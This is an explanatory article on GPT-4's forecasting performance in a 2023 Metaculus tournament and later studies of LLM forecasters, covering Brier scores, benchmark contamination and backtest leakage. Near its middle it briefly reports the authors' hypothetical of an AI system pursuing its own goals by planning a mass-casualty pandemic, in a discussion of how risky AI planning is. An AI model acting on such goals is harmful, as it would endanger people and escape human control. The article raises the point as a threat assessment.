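# Schoenegger and Park (2023): GPT-4 in a live forecasting tournament

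## Why test a language model on events that have not happened yet

In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in a forecasting tournament against people. The tournament ran from July to October 2023 on Metaculus, a website where members of the public estimate the probability of future events, and 843 people took part. On the 23 yes-or-no questions analyzed, the human crowd was far more accurate than GPT-4, whose accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of answering 50% every time.

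GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Such a system can answer questions, write code and sit exams. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) placed GPT-4 around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where the previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%. On the verbal part of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, GPT-4 reached roughly the 99th percentile. But exams have a weakness as a test of machines, which is the reason to try a forecasting tournament.

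### Memorised answers and open questions

A language model trained on much of the internet may have already seen theaim test's examples, or similar ones, during training. Researchers call this contamination. In a blog post about their study, Schoenegger and Park compare it to a student doing well on an exam by memorising the answers to past papers. When this happens, testers can't tell from a high score whether the model can handle a question it has never seen.

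OpenAI found that a minority of the exam questions had been in GPT-4's training data, so it scored each exam again without them and reported the lower of the two results. This was a sensible precaution, but it can only remove the overlaps that a check recognises. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that test questions also reach training data as paraphrases, translations, teaching materials and solution write-ups. Every file in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, contains a marker string so that developers can filter it out, yet OpenAI still found parts of BIG-bench in GPT-4's training set.

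Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) found evidence that contamination affected GPT-4's performance in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They took puzzles from two websites that have published them for years, Codeforces (programming contests) and Project Euler (mathematics to solve with code), and split them at September 2021, where most of GPT-4's training data ends. They counted each puzzle's mentions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a rough measure of how widely it had spread online. Among the older puzzles, GPT-4 did better on those with more mentions, even after allowing for difficulty. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count raised the odds of success by 4.5% on Codeforces and 47.8% on Project Euler. Among the newer puzzles, the link disappeared.

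GPT-4 solved none of the 73 newer Project Euler problems, but this is weak evidence because, without any successes, no link between success and GitHub mentions could appear. Codeforces provides better evidence. GPT-4 still passed some tests on the newer problems there, and the number of GitHub mentions made no difference. It also still did better on the easier problems than on the harder ones. Memory seems to explain part of its performance on the older problems, but far from all of it.

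Contamination has remained a problem since GPT-4. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes it as widespread, because people copy a new benchmark into code repositories, forums and derived datasets soon after its release, and the copies end up in the next round of training data.

Schoenegger and Park asked GPT-4 questions whose answers did not exist yet, so no training set could contain them. One was whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the moon. GPT-4 could still have learned relevant facts from its training data, such as how earlier landings went. Schoenegger and Park concede that the line between understanding and memorising is hard to draw, since whatever a model understands also comes from its training data. They wanted to know whether GPT-4 could apply what it had learned to new cases.

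Testing a language model on future events puts it at a disadvantage because it has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contains nothing (in GPT-4's case, very little). The tournament opened on July 3, 2023, about 22 months after GPT-4's cutoff. One question asked whether Mohamed Bazoum, the president of Niger, would return to power before August 31. Human forecasters could follow the news after the coup that had removed him, but GPT-4's training data ended long before the coup. Schoenegger and Park gave it the background text that Metaculus publishes with each question, which supplied some of the missing information but not all of it. A good score under these conditions would have been impressive, but a bad one is harder to interpret because either poor judgement or missing news would produce it.

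### How a Metaculus tournament works

The tournament was Metaculus' Quarterly Cup, a fairly relaxed competition. In the next cup in the series, Metaculus' *Q4 2023 Quarterly Cup* (2023), a few topical questions opened each week, and all were due to resolve by the end of the quarter. Beginners were as welcome as veterans. When the cup that GPT-4 had entered closed, Metaculus (2023) announced that each winner would receive a Metaculus-branded hat. So GPT-4's opponents were mostly volunteers who enjoy forecasting.

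Moderators review each question before it opens and spend most of their effort on the resolution criteria, the rules that fix in advance what will count as Yes. Metaculus likens these rules to a legal contract. One question in the study asked whether the US House of Representatives would vote, before October 1, 2023, on a Republican-introduced resolution to remove Kevin McCarthy as Speaker. A vote on a Democrat's resolution would not count, but a vote on a Republican's would, even if McCarthy survived it. The House voted him out on October 3, so a forecaster who had foreseen his removal but expected it a few days earlier would have scored badly.

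A binary question like this one normally resolves as Yes or No. If the facts remain unclear, the administrators resolve it as Ambiguous, and if events overturn an assumption behind the question, they annul it. Nobody receives a score in either case. Forecasters enter a probability and can revise it as often as they like until the question closes. Metaculus encourages them to revise it when news comes in.

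### The Brier score

To measure accuracy, Schoenegger and Park used the Brier score, which for a single question is

B = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and o is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible.

Take three hypothetical forecasts of the same event, 90%, 50% and 30%. If the event happens they score 0.01, 0.25 and 0.49.

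| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| 50% | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| 30% | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |

A forecast of 50% is half a unit away from either outcome, so its Brier score is 0.25 whatever happens. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* calls someone who always forecasts 50% a fence-sitter. Schoenegger and Park call 0.25 the no-information baseline. "50% baseline" is plainer and avoids implying that 0.25 is the best score possible without information about the individual questions. A forecaster who knows only that about one in five questions tends to resolve as Yes would average about 0.16 by answering 20% to all of them.

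The Brier score squares the error, so confident mistakes worsen it the most. Moving from 90% to 99% improves the score by about 0.01 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.17 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 90% to every question has to be right 70% of the time to match the score of someone who always answers 50%.

Exaggerating does not pay, and neither does hedging. If the true chance of an event is p, the expected score of a forecast f is

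p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term on the right is due to chance, and no forecaster can change it. The second is zero only when f equals p. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting the probability they believe, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

Metaculus ranks forecasters by a logarithmic score, so GPT-4's Brier score does not determine its place on the tournament's leaderboard. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, scores are based on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and tournaments in 2023 compared that figure with the one for the median forecast. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is proper, but it penalizes near-certain forecasts much more heavily when they are wrong. Its penalty grows without limit as a wrong forecast approaches 100%, whereas a Brier score can never exceed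 1.

### The crowd median

Metaculus combines the forecasts on each question into a single number called the Community Prediction. This is the median, or middle value, of the forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. One extreme forecast barely moves it. For example, if three people answer 80%, 60% and 20%, the median is 60%, and it stays at 60% if the lowest forecast drops to 1%.

The median is usually more accurate than most of the people who contribute to it. Metaculus gives the standard explanation, often called the wisdom of the crowd, which is that each person has separate information and biases, and the biases tend to cancel out. The median also updates more often than a single forecaster does, because it moves whenever any contributor reacts to news.

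The median forecast's advantage appears only over many questions. On any one binary question, about half the forecasters must do at least as well as the median, because their forecasts are on the side of it that turned out to be right. Suppose three forecasters predict three events, all of which happen. On each event one person answers 90%, one 70% and one 20%, and everyone gives each answer once. Each person's average Brier score is about 0.25, where lower is better, which is about the same as always answering 50%. The median is 70% every time and scores 0.09. A different person beats the median on each event, but everyone also answers 20% once, and the median avoids those bad misses.

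The example favors the crowd because the errors rotate so neatly among its members. If everyone errs in the same direction, perhaps because they all read the same mistaken article, the median does too. In practice, the crowd on Metaculus has done well. Its Community Prediction averaged a Brier score of 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021, and in the 2023 study the crowd median averaged 0.07 against GPT-4's 0.20. Copying the crowd works so well that Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens to make early forecasters think for themselves.

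All this makes the crowd's median forecast hard to beat. A single forecaster, human or machine, could be more accurate than most individuals in the tournament and still be less accurate than the median forecast.

### What earlier tests had found

Earlier models had forecast much less accurately than people. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, gathered 6,707 questions from Metaculus and two other forecasting sites into a benchmark named Autocast. The best model answered 65% of the true/false questions correctly, compared with 92% for the human crowd and 50% for random guessing. Larger models and models that could look up news articles tended to do better. But the largest model tested had only 4.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while GPT-3 already had 175 billion, so the result didn't show how well a model like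 GPT-4 would forecast.

In Autocast, Zou and colleagues also tested models on questions that had already resolved. To hide the answers, they built a news archive sorted by date and let each model retrieve only articles published before the question closed. They mention an earlier trial of GPT-3 on Metaculus questions without such a filter, so some of the answers would have been in its training data. A live tournament makes these precautions unnecessary, though Schoenegger and Park needed three months to collect 23 answers.

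## The 2023 experiment and its results

### How GPT-4 made its forecasts

The Quarterly Cup had 51 questions, and Schoenegger and Park analyzed the 23 binary ones. The topics included a strike at the Detroit carmakers, the Black Sea grain deal, a new coronavirus variant and the extent of Antarctic sea ice. They registered an analysis plan, which makes it harder to try several tests and report only the most striking one.

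Schoenegger and Park used GPT-4 through ChatGPT's web interface and opened a new chat for each question so that one answer could not influence the next. They left the temperature, which controls how random the output is, at its default. The default allows some randomness, so a second chat about the same question could have produced a different number.

Schoenegger and Park prompted GPT-4 to act as a superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. They wanted it to use superforecasters' habits, such as starting from how often similar events have happened before. They then pasted in the question, its background text and its resolution criteria.

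GPT-4 received detailed background text for the question about removing Speaker McCarthy. The text explained that McCarthy had needed 15 ballots to become Speaker in January 2023, and that his concessions to a group of Republicans now let any single member call a vote on removing him. It also mentioned that a journalist claimed on September 19 to have found a draft of a motion to remove him in a Capitol bathroom, which named Congressman Matt Gaetz as the member who would submit it.

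But most of the text made a vote look likely, and little of it helped with the harder question of whether the vote would come before October 1. The human forecasters could follow the House day by day. According to Metaculus' *Will a vote on a Republican-introduced resolution to vacate the Speaker* (2023), 83 people forecast this question between September 20 and September 30, and the crowd's final forecast was 1%. The question resolved as No.

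GPT-4 could not look anything up. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company disabled ChatGPT's web browsing on July 3, 2023, the day the tournament opened, because the feature sometimes displayed content in ways OpenAI did not want. OpenAI began restoring browsing on September 27, when the tournament was almost over. GPT-4 also made only one forecast per question, while human forecasters could revise theirs.

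To prevent those revisions from giving the crowd an unfair advantage, Schoenegger and Park compared each GPT-4 forecast with the crowd median from the same day. The typical question had 37 forecasters at that point, far fewer than the 843 who took part in the tournament.

On some questions, Schoenegger and Park also included the crowd's current forecast in the prompt. The paper's sentence about which questions these were seems to contain a slip, but the most natural reading is that they included the forecast whenever Metaculus was already displaying it. The forecast would often have been unavailable, because Metaculus announced when it launched the cup that it would hide the crowd's forecast for an extended period on many questions.

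On questions where GPT-4 had the crowd's forecast, it could have matched the crowd by copying that forecast, which would have reflected news that GPT-4 lacked. Its forecasts on those questions were therefore not independent of the crowd's, and its poor overall result is a little harder to blame on missing news alone.

### The crowd's lead

| | GPT-4 | Human crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.07 |
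| Standard deviation of the scores | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Forecasts on the right side of 50% | 16 of 23 | 22 of 23 |

A forecaster who gave 55% to the correct answer on every question would get a Brier score of about 0.20, like GPT-4, and one who gave it 74% would score about 0.07, like the crowd. Neither GPT-4 nor the crowd was nearly this consistent, so the percentages only illustrate the size of the gap between them.

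Schoenegger and Park compared the two averages with a t-test, which measures a gap against the variation in the data, and found t(44) = 3.11, p = .003. If GPT-4 and the crowd were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. The crowd was also closer to the truth on 18 of the 23 questions.

GPT-4's average Brier score was a little better than the 0.25 earned by forecasting 50% on every question, but not significantly so (p = .23). If GPT-4 were no better than this baseline, chance would still produce a difference at least this large nearly a quarter of the time.

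### How much 23 questions can support

Schoenegger and Park did not do the calculations in this part, which use the rounded averages, standard deviations and counts in their paper. The results are therefore approximate.

With 23 scores and a standard deviation of 0.18, the standard error of GPT-4's average is 0.18/√23, or about 0.04. This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.28. The interval contains 0.25, the score for forecasting 50% on every question, which is why the test found no significant difference from that baseline. But it also contains 0.15, which would be a respectable score, and 0.27, which would be worse than the baseline. The sample was too small to tell whether GPT-4 had a modest amount of skill or none.

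If GPT-4's true average score was 0.20 and its scores varied as much as they did here, a tournament would need about 100 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that it beat the baseline. Its 16 forecasts on the right side of 50% are also inconclusive, because someone who tossed a coin for each question would do at least that well about one time in 21.

Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* shows that this is a general problem with small tournaments, which can reveal only large differences in skill. Its simulation compared a perfect forecaster, who always knew the true probability, with others whose forecasts contained random errors. In a tournament of 50 questions, more than twice as many as GPT-4 answered, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect one about 24% of the time.

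The difference between GPT-4 and the crowd was large and robust. A sign test counts only how often each side won, so a few terrible forecasts can't determine its result. If GPT-4 and the crowd were equally likely to be closer to the truth on each question, one of them would win 18 or more of the 23 questions only about 1% of the time.

The t-test does have a flaw. Its 44 degrees of freedom show that it treated the scores as 46 separate results, 23 from GPT-4 and 23 from the crowd. In fact, they come in pairs because both forecast the same events. A surprising event would hurt both scores, and a paired test allows for this by looking at the gap on each question. Without the individual forecasts it isn't possible to run that test exactly, but it is possible to work out the worst case. The variance of the gap is

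s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations and r is the correlation between the scores. If GPT-4 and the crowd tended to struggle on the same questions, r is positive, the variance shrinks, and the evidence for the crowd's lead is stronger than Schoenegger and Park reported. The least favorable value is r = −1, which would mean that GPT-4 did best exactly where the crowd did worst. Even then, p would be about .03.

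Some of the questions also depend on one another. Two were about who would be the de facto leader of Gabon on September 30, one for General Brice Oligui Nguema and the other for Albert Ondo Ossa. Metaculus lists both men as options in a single question, *Who will be the de facto leader of Gabon*. The Nguema question resolved as Yes, so the Ossa question had to resolve as No, and anyone who was confident about Nguema got two good scores for one piece of knowledge. Leaving out either question would reduce the crowd's record to 17 wins out of 22 at worst, which still gives p of about .02 in a sign test. Other questions are more loosely linked, such as two about the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh. The 23 questions are therefore equivalent to somewhat fewer independent ones, though probably not few enough to erase the crowd's lead.

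### Adding GPT-4 to the crowd

A forecaster that is less accurate than the crowd can still be useful if its errors differ from the crowd's. Schoenegger and Park therefore combined GPT-4's forecasts with the crowd's. The combination scored 0.13, worse than the crowd's 0.07, and they concluded that models like GPT-4 were unlikely to add much to a combined forecast.

However, 0.13 is the average of the two Brier scores, not the score of an averaged forecast. Suppose GPT-4's forecast is 40%, the crowd's is 90%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.01, which average 0.185. Averaging the forecasts gives 65%, which scores about 0.12. Whenever the forecasts differ, the averaged forecast has a better Brier score than the average of the two scores, so 0.13 makes the combination look worse than it would have been.

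Their conclusion still holds, at least for a simple average. On a binary question, two forecasts always err in the same direction, too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't, so their errors can't cancel out. With scores of 0.20 and 0.07, an equal mix of GPT-4 and the crowd could not have scored better than about 0.07, whatever the individual forecasts were. It would have reached that score only if the crowd had been exactly right whenever GPT-4 was wrong. A mix that gave GPT-4 a much smaller weight might have helped slightly, but the published averages aren't enough to tell.

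### Possible explanations

Schoenegger and Park tested whether GPT-4 had been too cautious and found no significant evidence that it had. A model that keeps its forecasts close to 50% will score close to 0.25, even if it usually leans the right way. The spread of GPT-4's scores also rules out the possibility that all its forecasts were between 40% and 60%. Such forecasts can only score between 0.16 and 0.36, which is too narrow a range to produce GPT-4's standard deviation of 0.18.

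The writer gwern found the forecasts less bold, describing their distribution as "humped at 60%", as if GPT-4 had learned to agree mildly with whatever a question suggested. He made the remark in a comment on dynomight's blog post *Are language models good at making predictions?* (2023). For that post, dynomight had given GPT-4 5,000 resolved questions from Manifold, another forecasting site, and found it overconfident. Events that it rated 20% likely happened about 35–40% of the time, and events that it rated 80% likely happened only about 60–75% of the time.

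Manifold's questions are a rough test because many were about their writers' private plans, and dynomight could not rule out that GPT-4 had learned some of the answers in training. Still, the result shows why hedging is a weak explanation. Even a 60% forecast is overconfident if the forecaster has no idea what will happen, and GPT-4 would have scored better on Manifold by moving its more confident answers towards 50%.

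Schoenegger and Park also checked whether GPT-4's accuracy depended on how long a question ran, and again found no significant relationship. With so few questions, both tests could easily have missed a real effect.

Schoenegger and Park put more weight on the knowledge cutoff, since the background text could not bring GPT-4 fully up to date. They also suggested that its exam results came partly from memorized answers, which were no help in the tournament. These explanations could both be true. A search engine would fix much of the problem if GPT-4 lacked recent news, but would help less if it was relying on memory in place of judgment. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because every question was both new to GPT-4 and about a period it knew little about.

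The comparison was also lopsided, since a single answer from GPT-4 faced the median of many people. Schoenegger and Park acknowledge this objection but reply that GPT-4's training data contains the views of many people, so even one answer may draw on the wisdom of a crowd. This is only partly convincing, because the people whose writing went into the training data had not heard of the coup in Niger or the draft motion against McCarthy, so their errors about these events would not cancel out as those of informed forecasters do. A single answer also includes any randomness from the temperature setting, which averaging over several chats would have reduced. Losing to the median also doesn't show that GPT-4 was worse than a typical participant, since only a comparison with individuals could show that.

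### What Schoenegger and Park inferred

In their blog post, Schoenegger and Park drew two broader lessons, the first about employment. OpenAI's stated mission is to build systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and many jobs in business, policy and law depend on predicting what will happen. They concluded that even the best AI systems could not yet compete with people in jobs that rely heavily on such predictions.

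This was a reasonable description of GPT-4 working alone in the summer of 2023. But a lawyer or analyst who used GPT-4 at work could have given it recent documents and asked follow-up questions, and the experiment did not test how well it would forecast with such help.

The other lesson concerns the danger from AI systems that pursue their own goals. To carry out a long-term plan, a system has to anticipate what will happen. Schoenegger and Park give the example of a system trying to engineer a pandemic that kills as many people as possible, which would be much more dangerous if it were good at planning. Because GPT-4 forecast so poorly, they judged the present threat from long-term planning by AI to be "thankfully, quite low".

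Poor forecasting is weak evidence of poor planning. The tournament lasted three months, so none of its questions tested foresight over years. The questions were also about events that GPT-4 had no part in, while a planner mostly needs to predict the consequences of its own actions. To the extent that GPT-4 failed because it lacked news, we can infer little from its score about how dangerous the same model would be with internet access.

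Schoenegger and Park warned against taking comfort from the result. AI was improving so quickly, they wrote, that researchers needed to keep measuring how well it could forecast. They proposed combining forecasts from several models, giving models access to the internet, and having people and models forecast together. They soon tried combining models' forecasts in a second tournament.

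## Follow-up studies with more models, news search and past questions

### Twelve models in a second tournament

In the first tournament, GPT-4 gave a single answer to each question and competed against the median forecast of a human crowd. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) instead used the median forecast of 12 language models. They compared it with the human crowd's median on 31 binary questions in a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024 and had 925 human participants.

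This was another live test. Within 48 hours of a question opening, the researchers asked each model the question three times, including the background text and resolution criteria. The 12 models included GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and several small open models, and only three could search the web. The ensemble's forecast was the median of all the answers, up to 36 per question. The researchers took the human forecast from the end of the day the models answered, or from the end of the second day if the models had answered on the first.

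The ensemble's average Brier score was 0.20, significantly better than the 50% baseline (p = .026). The crowd scored 0.19, which was not significantly different from the ensemble's score (p = .85).

| Average Brier score | July–October 2023 (23 questions) | October 2023–January 2024 (31 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Ensemble of 12 models | not tested | 0.20 |
| Human crowd | 0.07 | 0.19 |

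The models caught up with the crowd mainly because the crowd's score went from 0.07 in the first tournament to 0.19, a difference of about three standard errors. The ensemble scored 0.20, the same as GPT-4 alone in the first tournament, so the comparison doesn't show that pooling forecasts helped the models catch up.

The questions were probably harder, since people are unlikely to have become much worse at forecasting in three months. Even someone who knew the true probability of every event would average a Brier score of about 0.07 if each event had a 92% or 8% chance of happening, and about 0.19 if each had a 75% or 25% chance. The crowd also had only a day or two to look into each question before the comparison.

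GPT-4 alone averaged 0.15 on the 31 questions, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The standard error is 0.11/√31, or about 0.02, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.19. GPT-4's average is about five standard errors below 0.25, the score for forecasting 50% on every question. So GPT-4 beat the 50% baseline in this tournament, after failing to beat it in the previous one. The two results don't contradict each other, because a change from 0.20 to 0.15 could easily be chance with so few questions. GPT-4 also had three attempts at each question this time instead of one.

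The ensemble scored better than nine of its 12 members but worse than GPT-4, so the study is not evidence that pooling beats using the best model. Pooling did protect against choosing a bad model, such as Cohere's Coral, which scored 0.38. Coral was the only model whose score differed significantly from any of the others.

### Whether the ensemble really matched the crowd

Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, so Schoenegger and his colleagues added an equivalence test, which they had not preregistered. This kind of test checks whether the data can rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. The ensemble passed with a margin of 0.081, which they acknowledged was wide.

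FutureSearch was more critical in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (2024). The company declared a conflict of interest at the start, because it develops AI forecasters and much of its work would be obsolete if a simple setup could forecast at a superhuman level. It pointed out that with a margin of 0.081, the human crowd, at 0.19, would count as equivalent to a forecaster who answers 50% to every question.

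With only 31 questions, the crowd would not have passed the test against such a forecaster, because its score is too uncertain. But the objection to the margin is sound, because the crowd could pass with more questions. A margin that can't separate a decent forecaster from one who always answers 50% is too loose to support the claim that models rival people. Lawrence Phillips and Peter Mühlbacher, who co-wrote the critique, also helped Schoenegger and colleagues find and correct a coding error in the test.

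FutureSearch also objected that 31 questions were too few and that the models had hardly any access to news. It gave the study's prompt to a later model, GPT-4o, and asked whether Israel and Hamas would make peace by the end of the year. The model didn't check whether they already had. The complaint about sample size is hard to answer, but the one about news is weaker, because a good score in a live test counts however little the forecaster knew. FutureSearch did not claim that answers had leaked to the models, which would have been implausible because nobody knew the answers when the forecasts were made.

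The models also leaned towards Yes. Their average forecast was 57% and their median 60%, but only 14 of the 31 questions (45%) resolved Yes. Schoenegger and colleagues compared this lean to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of content. It also resembles the hump at 60% that gwern had noticed in GPT-4's earlier forecasts. Still, an unbiased forecaster whose forecasts averaged 57% would see 14 or fewer Yes answers about one time in ten, so 31 questions are too few to establish the bias firmly.

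### Giving the model current news

The 2023 experiment could not separate the effect of lacking news from the effect of poor judgment. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) partly addressed this in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* by building a forecasting system that looked up news and measuring how much worse it did without the news. They tested it on 914 binary questions from Metaculus and four other platforms. The questions had all opened after June 1, 2023, later than the models' knowledge cutoffs, and had already resolved.

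The system worked in four steps:

1. **Search.** A model wrote search queries about the question itself and about smaller questions that bear on it. For an election, the first kind of query might look for polls and the second for campaign finances or economic figures. Two news services returned articles published before the simulated forecast date.
2. **Filter.** GPT-3.5 rated each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words. The system discarded the low-rated articles, had GPT-3.5 summarize the rest and kept the 15 most relevant summaries.
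3. **Reason.** GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, rephrased the question, listed arguments for both outcomes, weighed them and made a first forecast. The prompt then told it to check for overconfidence and consider how often similar events had happened.
4. **Combine.** The system collected three forecasts from GPT-4 Turbo and three from a specially trained GPT-4, and averaged them in a way that reduced the influence of extreme answers.

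To train the special version, Halawi and colleagues ran their system on older questions and kept the answers that had beaten the human crowd. They discarded any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's, because training on extreme forecasts that happened to be right would have made the model overconfident.

| Forecaster | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% baseline | 0.250 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.219 |
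| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 0.208 |
| System without news or special training | 0.206 |
| System with news but no special training | 0.186 |
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |

The GPT-4 in the second row had the same September 2021 knowledge cutoff as the one in the first tournament. Its score of 0.219 is more than four standard errors better than 0.25, so GPT-4 by itself had some forecasting skill, but not much. The score is also well inside the interval of 0.12 to 0.28 estimated from the 23 questions.

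News improved the system's score from 0.206 to 0.186, which is about a third of the distance to the crowd. In a worked example from the paper, FutureSearch found that the system's search had returned YouTube links and random users' tweets. A better search might have closed more of the gap, so the remaining two thirds may not all be due to poor judgment.

FutureSearch nevertheless considered this by far the best of the four papers it reviewed. It mainly objected to the summary's claim that the system "nears the crowd aggregate". The system trailed the crowd by 0.03, and Halawi and colleagues had themselves called 0.02 a large margin when comparing models with the 50% baseline.

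The system did beat the crowd, 0.240 to 0.247, on a selected set of early forecasts for which it had found at least five relevant articles and the crowd's own forecast was between 30% and 70%. The win was narrow, and both scores are barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

### Combining people and models

Schoenegger and Park had also proposed that people and models forecast together. In a second study on the same 31 questions, Schoenegger and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 for a forecast, showed them the crowd median and invited them to revise. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14, and Claude 2's improved more. The researchers reported improvements of between 17% and 28%.

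The models would have done better still by averaging their first forecasts with the crowd median. In the preprint, Schoenegger and colleagues report that this averaging gave a score of 0.12, significantly better than the 0.13 and 0.14 that GPT-4 and Claude 2 reached in the same analysis by revising their forecasts themselves. The models moved their forecasts in the right direction, but the size of the change was less accurate than with simple averaging.

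To show that a model adds something to the crowd, researchers have to find a mixture of the two forecasts that beats the crowd alone. Halawi and colleagues found a small gain with a weighted average that gave the crowd's forecast four times the weight of their system's. It scored 0.146, against 0.149 for the crowd alone.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) had 991 people forecast six quantities, such as the dollar–ruble exchange rate, with an LLM assistant. Those who could consult GPT-4 Turbo were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group, even when it was told to be overconfident and ignore how often things usually happen. The control group had a weaker model that was told not to forecast, so the experiment doesn't show how much better people do with an assistant than without one. The comparison between the two GPT-4 Turbo assistants also depended on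 one question about Bitcoin. Without that question, the assistant meant to give good advice improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%.

### The trouble with past questions

Halawi and colleagues could score 914 questions because they used a backtest, in which a model forecasts questions that have already resolved. The model is meant to have only the information available on the forecast date. Backtesting is much faster than waiting for events, but it risks temporal leakage, in which later information reaches the model.

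Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. They searched the web for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organization that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated January 14, 2024, yet it mentioned the prize. Websites often update a page without changing its date, so a date filter lets the new text through. A model that read this page during a backtest would appear to have predicted the prize nine months ahead.

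The choice of questions can also leak answers. Halawi and colleagues used only questions that had resolved by January 2024, including one on whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. That question could not have resolved to No until 2036, so anyone who knows it has already resolved can deduce the answer is Yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions had this flaw.

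The effect on the score was probably small. If leakage let the system get all these questions exactly right when it would otherwise have averaged 0.18 on them, its overall score improved by about 0.007. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that models exploited such clues. Leakage makes a model look better, so removing it would not change the main finding that the system was less accurate than the crowd.

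Leakage is a bigger problem for claims that a model beats people. FutureSearch raised this objection to *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, a 2024 paper in which Phan and colleagues claimed that a simple GPT-4o system outperformed the Metaculus crowd. Halawi tried the system on other questions and could not reproduce the result.

### Stronger models on past questions

By 2025, researchers could repeat these tests with much better models. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024, with news summaries provided. OpenAI's o3, which works through a problem at length before answering, did best on the main set of 334 questions, with a score of 0.135. GPT-4o, released a year earlier, scored 0.188.

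Lu also checked for leakage. The news for the main set came from an archive with a date filter, but Lu had saved the articles for the other 130 questions on the day each question opened, so those articles could not contain the outcome. The score for o3 on these questions was 0.138, almost the same as on the main set, so leaks through the news archive probably did not inflate its result much.

The comparison with people is much less reliable. Lu concludes that the best models have passed the human crowd but remain far behind experts. The crowd's score, 0.149, comes from Halawi and colleagues' study, which used different questions. A crowd's score can more than double from one set of questions to another, as it did between the two Metaculus tournaments of 2023.

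The claim about experts compares a median with an average. Metaculus paid a group of proven forecasters to answer 157 of the questions in the main set, and Lu compares the median of their scores on individual questions, 0.0225, with o3's average score, 0.135. A few bad misses can raise an average a lot without changing the median. When averages are compared, neither side is clearly ahead. The experts averaged 0.157 on their 157 questions, slightly worse than o3, though o3 answered more questions and the difference is within the range of chance. On 41 of the later questions, the experts averaged 0.122, slightly better than o3 did on all 130.

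Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) had a stronger comparison in *AIA Forecaster*. They built their forecasting system at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a model research each question separately, choosing new searches based on earlier results. A supervising model then looks for disagreements among them and runs more searches to settle these. If it is highly confident in a correction, its forecast replaces the average of the ten.

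A last step moves the forecast away from 50%, because Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge too much. If p is the forecast so far, the final forecast q satisfies

log(q/(1 − q)) = √3 · log(p/(1 − p))

This adjustment changes a 60% forecast to about 67% and an 85% forecast to about 95%. It helps only if the original forecasts are usually on the right side of 50%, and it increases the error when they are on the wrong side.

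On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that includes human forecasts, the system scored 0.108. The superforecasters' median scored 0.111, which is statistically indistinguishable, and the median of a survey of the general public scored 0.145. The system made its forecasts after the events, so leakage could have helped it but not the superforecasters, who made theirs beforehand.

Alur and colleagues therefore checked whether the search results leaked information from after the forecast date. They used a model to flag suspicious results, checked 502 results by hand and estimated that about 1.65% of all results contained leaks. Removing every flagged forecast changed the score of a simpler version of the system only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Leaks that both the model and the human checkers missed could still have had some effect, but there is no sign that they explain the result.

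The system did less well against a prediction market, where people bet money on events and the price serves as a forecast. On 1,610 test items, covering 322 markets at five dates each, the system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. A mixture of the two that gave the system about a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either alone, so the system's forecasts contained information that the market price did not reflect.

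Alur and colleagues also tried the system on markets that were still open in August 2025. On the 64 that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111, but the sample was too small to tell the two apart. When the researchers switched off the system's search, its score worsened to 0.361, far worse than answering 50% every time. Without news, a system that could match superforecasters on the benchmark did worse than GPT-4 had in 2023, so GPT-4's score in that tournament is a poor guide to its judgment.

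## Stronger models in live comparisons with people

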